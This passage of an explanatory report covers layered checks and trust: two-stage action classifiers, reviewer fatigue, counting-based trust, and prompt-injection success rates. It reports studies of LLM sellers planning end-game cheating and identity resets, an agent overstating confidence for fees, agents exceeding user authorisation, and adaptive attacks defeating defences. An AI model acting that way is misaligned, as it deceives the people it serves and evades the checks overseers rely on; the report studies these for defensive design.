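Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the same problem. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes what insiders call the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. These goals conflict because every safeguard against an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

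To prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation, designers of nuclear weapons require several conditions to be met at once. The firing system in a modern US weapon has two independent gates, called stronglinks, that keep electrical energy away from the parts that could detonate it. One opens only when a person enters a signal that the weapon does not store. The other typically opens when sensors detect the expected flight path. Lightning or fire is very unlikely to imitate either signal, and if one gate has a flaw, the other is still in place.

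The official limit for a premature nuclear detonation in an accident is one in a million. To see why independence is so important, suppose each gate had a one in 1,000 chance of opening by mistake. Both would open one time in a million if they failed independently. If one failure in ten had a cause that opened both, the chance would be about one in 10,000. (The real gates are far more reliable than this.)

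The two-person rule applies the same idea to people. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the task to detect a wrong or unauthorised step. Someone who signs whatever a colleague signs would add no protection. A company that requires two approvals for a new bank account should likewise give both employees the invoice, the old account details and enough time to compare them.

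The rule does not cover the decision to use the weapons, which in the United States the President alone makes. War on the Rocks points out that a state that strongly prefers "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use. At the extreme, it might build a "dead hand" system that launches missiles even if its leaders are dead.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document on missile warning, which later rules may have replaced. The document calls for "dual phenomenology", meaning that infrared satellites and ground radar should both detect a launch. Solar glare can look like a missile on an infrared sensor, so two infrared satellites could make the same mistake, but glare is unlikely to create a matching track on radar.

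The same document sets a different standard for short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field. Commanders there have little time to react, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The standards differ because soldiers who take shelter from a missile that does not exist lose a few minutes, whereas a false warning of a nuclear attack could start a nuclear war.

### A fast check followed by a careful one

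Running every check on every input is often wasteful. Böttcher and colleagues show that running two tests in sequence gives the same error rates as running both at once, but requires fewer tests in total. Suppose the purchasing agent refuses a request only if the classifier flags it and a phone call then fails to confirm it. At the 2% threshold, staff need to make calls only for the 1,070 flagged requests, which costs $214,000 instead of the $2 million needed to check every request by phone.

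The call can rescue an honest supplier but cannot catch a thief whom the classifier has already let through. The first check should therefore flag inputs readily. If a call exposes 97% of hostile requests and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones, the total cost is about $1.11 million with the classifier at 2% and about $939,000 with it at 0.5%. (The earlier figure of $813,000 for the 0.5% setting assumed that calls never gave the wrong answer.)

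Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, uses a similar sequence. It originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)*, new interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. The classifier judges the actions the agent is about to take, not the messages it has received. Missing a dangerous action corresponds to a false acceptance, and blocking an ordinary one to a false rejection.

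Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no answer from a model with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on its employees' ordinary actions, on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

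| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the wrongly flagged actions, but it also clears some dangerous ones. It reviews only flagged actions, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed, and adding it can only increase the number of misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

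The 17% comes from only 52 cases, or about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The larger test on artificial leaks shows the same pattern. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode from outside on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate.

The second look reduces wrong blocks by 8.1 percentage points but raises misses by 10.4, so its value depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If one in 100 is dangerous, that limit falls to about 77. The ratio of harms is probably well below both limits for a programmer editing a private draft, but it may be above both for an agent with access to a company's main database.

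Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a file cannot reach it directly. A separate detector scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious material. Because the two checks receive different inputs, they are less likely to fail together than two classifiers that read the same text.

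### Wrong blocks, retries and handoffs

Even a wrong-block rate of 0.4% matters in a long task, because the task involves many actions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 100 checked actions is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Over 1,000 actions it is 98%. The first stage alone would block an average of 8.5 of every 100 ordinary actions.

Wrong blocks are tolerable because a block rarely ends the task. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of working around the block, so a wrong block usually means one more attempt. In the threshold formula, easy retries make a false rejection less harmful, which raises the cost ratio and justifies a stricter check.

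Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic limits this by stopping the agent and asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, the program ends.

When one agent delegates work to another, auto mode's classifier checks both the delegation and the returned work. It can refuse the delegation. A task the user never wanted is easiest to recognise before it is handed over, because the second agent will treat its instructions as if they came from the user. When the work comes back, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, in case something that agent read misled it. If the review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

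A warning preserves finished work if the alarm is false. But the agent that receives the warning must still decide whether to use the result, and may decide badly. A warning is probably enough for a returned stock report, but if the result is a new account number for a $5 million supplier, the manufacturer should hold it until someone has confirmed it.

### How well people review

Companies often treat a person's approval as the final safeguard, so it needs testing like any other check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

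Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if the errors had been independent.

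Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results as it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. An engineer who would have to repair the damage might read more carefully. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that this classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from a different test.

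Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

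People do better when they can see what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the manufacturer's. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices, but a hostile note leads the agent to put the raw invoice data in the file. The approval prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but doesn't reveal that the file contains the raw data.

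They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, with one of four approval screens:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
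| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. If one request in 100 were unsafe, replacing the first screen with the last would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above about 19, ignoring the extra time.

Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Reviewers in real companies also usually see few dangerous requests among many ordinary ones. The statement of the overall effect also has to come from software that tracks where data has been, which detected 89% of violations in a separate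 test. A reviewer who relies on the statement may well approve the violations that the software misses.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run general checks that were not designed to expose those defects.

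### Reviewers who get tired

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change. In *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, software practitioners said they had given up reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust.

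Sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe if each review makes the next one less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

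| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue, so the simulation shows what would follow from it, not how real people behave. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the exact shares don't carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that vigilance declines, but its testers reviewed poorly even at the start.

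A company with limited reviewing time should first review the requests closest to the threshold, because deciding them without a review has the highest expected loss.

The amount at stake matters even more. For the $5 million account change, where a false rejection costs $12,000, a perfect review can save almost $12,000. For the $50 order, it can save at most $8, when the order is at its 20% threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* reports that Microsoft similarly advises sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

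The quality of the first check also determines how many reviewers a company needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed people to review 29.6% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed them to review 39.2%. Buyers should therefore ask both how accurate a system is without help and how much review it needs to meet their target.

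### When almost everything goes to the reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but its threshold can still be wrong. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples. Each detector could accept an input, refuse it or pass it to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To bring the share of attacks accepted below 1%, each detector had to pass more than 91.8% of inputs to GPT-5.5, and the combined system still refused 41% to 46% of legitimate inputs.

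Sending the reviewer more inputs reduced misses mainly because it refused nearly everything. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid misses above all else, so it refused anything it scored above 5.27%. On the 1,000 examples used to choose this threshold, it missed no attacks but refused 98.6% of honest inputs, so passing a doubtful input to such a reviewer is almost the same as refusing it.

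The 5.27% threshold produced an extreme policy because the reviewer gave almost every honest input in that sample a higher score. The threshold itself looks moderate. By the formula, it would suit a cost ratio of about 18 if the reviewer's scores were calibrated.

At a less strict threshold of 50%, the reviewer alone missed 17.1% of attacks and refused 13.0% of honest inputs. Suppose these rates applied to 10,000 inputs, 100 of them hostile. The strict system with the fewest false rejections would accept about one hostile input and refuse about 4,010 honest ones, while the reviewer at 50% would accept 17 and refuse about 1,290. Both send nearly every input to the reviewer, so they need a similar amount of review. The strict system does less harm overall only if a false acceptance is at least 170 times as bad as a false rejection, so it would suit the $5 million account change but not the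 $40,000 payment.

These figures are a rough guide, because attacks made up 88% of the test and most came from one benchmark. Lan and colleagues found the 91.8% figure by looking at the test results, so a company that fixed its settings beforehand might miss the 1% target. The problem with the reviewer's threshold does not depend on the exact figures. A company that adds a reviewer should measure both errors for the whole sequence before the system goes live, and base the reviewer's threshold on the costs of the final decision.

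## Adjusting trust in an agent as its record grows

A reviewer or classifier judges each request on its own. An agent that deals with the same partner every week can also consider how earlier dealings turned out, and a good enough record can replace some of the checking.

### Counting honest dealings

The simplest rule needs only the number of dealings so far, n, and the number of those that turned out bad, b. The expected chance that the next one is bad is

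(b + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession lets an agent estimate the chance that its next dealing with another agent will be bad. It follows from Bayes' rule if the agent starts with an even prior, treating every rate of bad dealings from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n honest dealings and no bad ones, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so it falls from 1/2 before the first dealing to 1/3 after one honest dealing and 1/12 after ten.

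The agent can act without a check once this estimate has fallen to its threshold, 1 / (1 + R). That happens when n reaches R − 1, so the agent needs about as many clean dealings as its cost ratio:

| Request | Cost ratio | Threshold | Clean dealings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 order | 4 | 20% | 3 |
| $40,000 payment | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| $5 million account change | 250 | 0.4% | 249 |

If the agent can also check a payment with a phone call that costs $200, it should accept a $40,000 payment unchecked only when the estimated chance that the payment is bad is below 0.5%, which takes 198 clean dealings.

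An even prior is harsh on a new supplier because it sets the initial chance of a hostile request at 50%, when the manufacturer's base rate is 1%. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) notes that simple technical systems often have to start from a 50-50 guess. A manufacturer with years of payment records can do better, for example by counting its experience with other suppliers as 100 earlier dealings, one of them bad. The estimated chance of a hostile request after n clean dealings is then 1/(n + 100), and one clean dealing is enough for a $40,000 payment. The right number of earlier dealings to count depends on how closely the new supplier resembles the others.

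Burgess describes trust as a record combined with a rate of checking. The less an agent trusts a partner, the more often it checks that partner. The rate varies with the square root of the shortfall in trust, so cutting the shortfall to a quarter halves the checking. The formula comes from an analogy with kinetic energy, so its exact shape is only a suggestion. But reducing the checks gradually is sensible, because a dishonest partner who knows that checks stop after the 99th interaction will wait until the 100th to cheat.

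### Building trust in order to betray it

The counting rule assumes that an agent is as likely to cheat in the next dealing as in earlier ones, but a thief can deal honestly until there is enough money to steal. A new supplier could deliver 99 boxes of drill bits, earning a small profit on each, and then ask for $40,000 in advance. A buyer using the rule would estimate the risk of being cheated at 1 in 101, the same as for one more box.

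Tools for AI agents have been compromised similarly. The email company Postmark reports that somebody published a fake tool under its name, built trust over 15 versions and then, in the next one, added a backdoor that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. According to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, the change took one line of code, and people were downloading the tool about 1,500 times a week. After 15 clean versions, the counting rule gives a 1 in 17 chance (about 6%) that the next is bad, so a company with a cost ratio of 100 should still have been inspecting each update. After 150 clean versions, a company following the rule would have stopped inspecting updates and missed the backdoor.

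Language models can form such plans without being told to. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds, and told the sellers to maximise profit. When asked about their plans before acting, all the sellers intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer matters, and 63% intended to shed a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. About 23% planned to build a record on small sales and cheat on large ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and the simulated buyers bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. When sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they lost if the claim proved false, misdescribed goods fell from about 13% of sales to 3%.

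A good record gives a partner more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain. Suppose a supplier expects $30,000 of future profit from the manufacturer. Cheating on a $50 order would forfeit that profit for very little, but stealing a $40,000 advance would leave the supplier $10,000 better off even if the two never traded again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice and finds conditions under which the temptation grows with the record, because customers entrust more to an agent with a better one. The paper also shows that an agent has more reason to cheat if part of its record survives the misconduct. If the supplier could win back half its business afterwards, cheating would cost it only $15,000 in future profit.

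A partner's record therefore counts only for requests with similar stakes. If a supplier has a record of 300 clean orders of $50 and three clean payments of $40,000, the combined record gives a risk of 1 in 305, well below the 1% threshold. The large payments alone give a risk of 1 in 5, which is the figure to use for the next large payment. The kind of request also matters. Years of correct invoices are weak evidence that a request to change a bank account is genuine, because a thief who had broken into an honest supplier's email would make the same request.

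Records from strangers need even more care. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry, kept on several blockchains, where customers rate AI agents. Fabricating a reputation there took only one entry and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. The study recommends tying each rating to a transaction that others can verify, such as a settled payment, and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Until a registry does this, the purchasing agent should count only its own dealings and those of companies it knows.

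### How models trust a reliable teammate

Many agents have no explicit rule for using another agent's record, so the underlying model determines how the record is used. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured what six models do in that situation.

Chen's test is a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it can see which teammates endorse an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

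The model under test played three of the agents, and the fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen had set. Chen measured trust by comparing the number of paid checks the model made per game with the number it made when it remembered nothing from earlier games. This separates trust based on a record from the model's general caution.

| Model | Checks with no memory | Checks with a reliable teammate | Checks after one failure in the first game |
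|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When the teammate was always right, the four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all.

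A single failure in the first game kept Gemini 3.1 Pro checking as much as if it had no memory, although the teammate was right in the next ten games. Sonnet checked no more in total than it did with a perfect teammate, and Opus and GPT-5.1 fell between these two levels. Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed. Checking declined as the reliable games accumulated, but for most models it did not return to the low level within the 11 games.

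The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After that single failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistake. Checking everyone makes sense if the teammates run the same software and might share the fault, but otherwise it wastes coins.

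The timing of failures mattered more than their number. When the teammate failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the teammate failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet aimed only 24% at it, even though the last failure was more recent. The counting rule would give the same estimate in both cases, 3/13 after 11 games. The models' reaction may be better, since two failures in a row are more likely to mean that something has broken than two spaced apart.

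GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the highest score in every scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked most, had the lowest. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents came from rounds when nobody volunteered. Combining Chen's figures for survival and causes of death shows a tradeoff between wrong passwords and indecision. Wrong passwords killed fewer than 1% of Flash's agents and about 5% of GPT-5.1's, but indecision killed about 56% of Flash's and about 11% of GPT-5.1's.

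Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. The extreme result comes mainly from one small model, although indecision caused most of the deaths for all six models. In the game, delay leads to death, whereas a purchasing agent that hesitates makes a supplier wait. The scripted teammate also never tried to exploit the trust it had earned. A partner that behaved well for ten games to cheat in the eleventh would probably have done best against the models that had stopped checking.

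### When one lie hides among many truths

A partner can also be honest about nearly everything and lie persistently about one thing. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in connected cars, which share what their sensors detect. A hacked car might report 19 vehicles correctly and omit the one about to cross another driver's path.

Averaging over all of an agent's reports hides a repeated lie about one object. Suppose the car reports on 20 objects in each of ten video frames and lies about the same one every time. The counting rule applied to all 200 reports gives an error rate of 11/202, or about 5%, which could also come from a mediocre sensor. Applied only to the reports on that object, it gives 11/12, or 92%. Watching for longer does not help. The overall rate is still about 5% after 100 frames, because the ratio of lies to true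 reports stays the same.

The obvious remedy is to score each object separately and judge the car by its worst score. But honest sensors make many brief mistakes, especially about distant objects, and with enough objects almost every car would have one bad score. The researchers' method, SABER, therefore works in two tiers:

1. The first tier keeps an overall trust score for each car, using an existing method called MATE.
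2. A screening step keeps a running total for each pair of a car and a nearby object. The total rises when the car omits something it should see or reports something that matches no known object, and falls when it does neither.
3. When a total passes a set limit, the pair enters the second tier and gets its own trust score. SABER compares the car's reports with those of the other cars and leaves out the car's own, so that it cannot vouch for itself. A contradiction counts for more when the others' evidence is strong.
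4. The car's final score is the lowest among its overall score and the scores of its suspect pairs. Correct reports about other objects cannot raise it.

They tested SABER on 688 cases from a simulated driving dataset. These are the results when cars shared lists of objects and the attacker lied about one of them for ten frames:

| Attack | Method | Attackers caught | Honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
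| Hiding a real object | MATE alone | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Inventing an object | MATE alone | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

When attackers invent objects, SABER misses fewer attackers than MATE and flags fewer honest cars. When attackers hide objects, SABER misses more attackers at these settings but flags far fewer honest cars, and it separates attackers from honest cars better over the full range of thresholds. Making MATE four times as severe raised its catch rate for invented objects to only 36%, and it then flagged 32% of honest cars.

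SABER needs time to catch an attacker. It caught only 1% of attackers who reported a nonexistent object for five frames and 27% of those who kept it up for seven. It also cannot settle a dispute about something no other car can see. A single false account number is like an attack that lasts one frame, so this method would not stop it.

The method suits a supplier that cheats repeatedly in one line of business. Suppose a supplier has delivered 200 orders of bolts in full, but five of its six steel orders were short. The estimated chance of a short order is 6/208, or about 3%, across all orders and 6/8, or 75%, for steel. The purchasing agent should use the steel estimate to set how closely it checks this supplier, at least until somebody finds out why the steel is short.

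### When an agent gains from sounding confident

A partner's stated confidence could supplement a short record. Chergui and colleagues' network agents, for example, give a report more weight when its sender is more confident. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the sender benefits from being believed.

In their model, a user can do a task herself, which always works, or pay an agent a smaller fee to do it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how capable it is, and she sees the agent's results only when she delegates.

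Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, 60% of tasks are easy, and delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that half of all agents are strategic and always claim high confidence, while the rest claim it only on easy tasks. Out of 100 tasks, agents then claim high confidence on 60 easy ones and 20 hard ones. The chance of success after such a claim is 75%, so the user should delegate. If 90% of agents are strategic, they claim high confidence on 36 hard tasks and the chance falls to 67.5%, so the user should do the work herself.

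In the last round of the game, this reasoning leads to one of three outcomes, apart from borderline cases:

- Under blind trust, the user delegates whatever the agent reports. This requires a very strong reputation for ability, so that even a low report probably comes from an easy task.
- Under conditional trust, she delegates only after a high report, and every strategic agent therefore reports high confidence on every task.
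- Under distrust, she never delegates, because bluffs are too common for the agent's ability.

Always reporting honestly is never an equilibrium for strategic agents. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

When another round follows, the agent also considers its reputation. If its reputation would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, so a record that strong encourages exaggeration. If one failure would destroy its reputation, the agent still bluffs every time when it cares enough about the current fee. When it cares less, it bluffs only some of the time, and does so more often the more the user trusts it.

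Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game's incentives raised its overconfidence from about 10 to 19 percentage points and halved the difference in stated confidence between its right and wrong answers. The researchers calculate that the model's reporting in the first experiment would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could gain by delegating. Most of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so a more sceptical user could not recover it.

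The theory covers only two rounds, and a real agent may have other reasons to be honest. But many real contracts include a fee like the one in the game. A company that pays an agent for each task it takes on, whatever the result, should expect the agent to overstate its confidence. The company can pay for results instead, or it can record how often the agent was right when it claimed to be 90% sure and use that figure instead of the claim.

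### How fast to grant, withdraw and restore trust

The manufacturer can use the counting rule as a guide to how quickly to grant trust, provided that its agent counts only similar dealings. Three clean $50 orders take a week or two, but 99 clean payments of $40,000 take more than eight years at one a month. Most suppliers change banks so rarely that they will never have a useful record of account changes. For large or rare requests, the manufacturer should plan to keep checking indefinitely. For the rest, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority, in which agents with little trust face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with little intervention. If the limit rises in small steps, a partner that plans to cheat must first be honest at each level, and gains less when it does cheat.

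An agent has to withdraw trust faster than the counting rule allows. After 1,000 clean payments of $40,000 and one theft, the rule puts the risk at 2/1,003, or 0.2%, so the agent would go on paying. It would refuse only after ten thefts totaling $400,000. Counting only the last 100 dealings fixes this, because one theft then raises the estimate to about 2%. But the estimate can then never fall below 1/102, which is too high for a $5 million account change.

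SABER's running total is useful here because it rises quickly when bad dealings cluster. Suppose 1% of a normal partner's dealings go wrong, and the manufacturer wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 10%. Each bad dealing then adds 2.3 to the total (the logarithm of 10% / 1%) and each good one subtracts about 0.1, with a minimum of zero. Two bad dealings in a row bring the total to 4.6, but if 20 good ones separate them, it reaches only 2.7. With a limit of 4, the agent would investigate the partner in the first case and carry on in the second. This suits late deliveries and wrong quantities, but a confirmed theft should end unchecked payments at once, whatever the total.

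Someone has to find out what went wrong before trust can be restored. If a thief broke into an honest supplier's system and the supplier has since secured it, the manufacturer can treat the supplier as a newcomer again, with small orders and frequent checks. If the agent refused the supplier forever, it would never learn whether the supplier had improved. Treating the supplier much worse than a newcomer may not work either. If new identities are easy to create, the supplier will come back under another name, as most of the simulated sellers intended to. A harsher penalty works only when the manufacturer verifies who is behind each new account.

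### When the model or the owner changes

A partner's record can also lose its value without misconduct. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that evidence about an agent should expire after a set time, and that changing the agent's underlying model should cancel the earlier evidence and require new tests.

If updates are frequent, cancelling the whole record each time keeps the estimate high. For an agent that handles 30 dealings a month and gets a new model every month, the estimate could never fall below 1/32, or about 3%. A compromise is to give the old record less weight, for example by counting 100 clean dealings as ten, and to make up the difference with tests. When the manufacturer updates its own inventory agent, it can compare the old and new versions by running both on the messages it uses to test its checks. It cannot do this with a supplier's agent,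 so it should require suppliers to announce updates in advance.

When a supplier changes, the parts of its record that depended on what changed become weaker evidence. If the supplier keeps its owner but replaces its agent's model, years of fair dealing are still evidence that the owner is honest, but they are no longer good evidence that the agent will spot a prompt injection or copy an account number correctly. If the supplier is sold and keeps its software, the record is still evidence of the agent's competence, but no longer good evidence of the owner's honesty. The new owner inherits the name, the keys and the good record, and may have bought the company for that record. The purchasing agent should then go back to checking large payments as it would for a stranger, even though every message still carries a valid signature.

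## Limiting what an accepted input can do

A thief who fails to fool the purchasing agent can try again. If the false acceptance rate is 1% and attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The false acceptance rate measures the risk from a single message, so the total risk also depends on how many messages the attacker chooses to send.

In tests, success rises with the number of attempts, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The first two rows below come from a 2026 benchmark that Schneier discusses in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other rows are about an older model and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

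| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. This variation offers little protection if the attacker can choose the situation. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% even with added safeguards.

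Attackers also learn from their failures. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of 12 published defences withstood strong attacks designed to get around them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against attackers that revised each attempt based on the outcome of the last. Defences that had stopped most fixed attacks, including the detector PIGuard, let through up to 50% of these adaptive attacks. A detector's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate.

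*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before sending it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code can search a reply for a known secret. It could also compare a payment's account number with the one on file, but it could not determine whether a new number is genuine.

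### Why the base rate depends on the threshold

Suppose that breaking into a supplier's email costs a thief $2,000 in time and tools, and that one accepted request brings in $40,000. At the purchasing agent's 2% threshold, 20% of hostile requests succeed, so an attack brings in $8,000 on average. At 0.5%, only 5% succeed and the thief breaks even. If the manufacturer sees little fraud at the 0.5% threshold and relaxes it, fraud becomes profitable again.

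Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. In a simple version, the manufacturer either spends $200 to phone the supplier, which always exposes a thief, or accepts the request unchecked. Someone able to attack chooses whether to do so.

| | Thief attacks | Thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer phones** | Manufacturer loses $200, thief loses $2,000 | Manufacturer loses $200 |
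| **Manufacturer accepts unchecked** | Manufacturer loses $40,000, thief gains $38,000 | Nobody loses anything |

No cell is stable. If the manufacturer always phones, thieves stay away and the calls waste money, but if it then stops phoning, thieves come back. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The manufacturer phones about 95% of the time, which leaves a thief a 5% chance of $40,000. That chance is worth $2,000, the cost of an attack. Thieves attack just often enough to make one request in 200 hostile. At that rate, a $200 call saves $200 on average (0.5% of $40,000).

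The base rate in this game depends on the manufacturer's own costs. If a call cost $100 instead of $200, only one request in 400 would be hostile. Making attacks more expensive for thieves would reduce the number of calls but not the share of requests that are hostile. Real thieves don't know the checking rate exactly and take time to notice when it changes, so the actual base rate would probably drift up and down. But a manufacturer that sets its threshold from last year's base rate should expect the new threshold to change the base rate this year.

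### Recalculating the threshold after a cap and a delay

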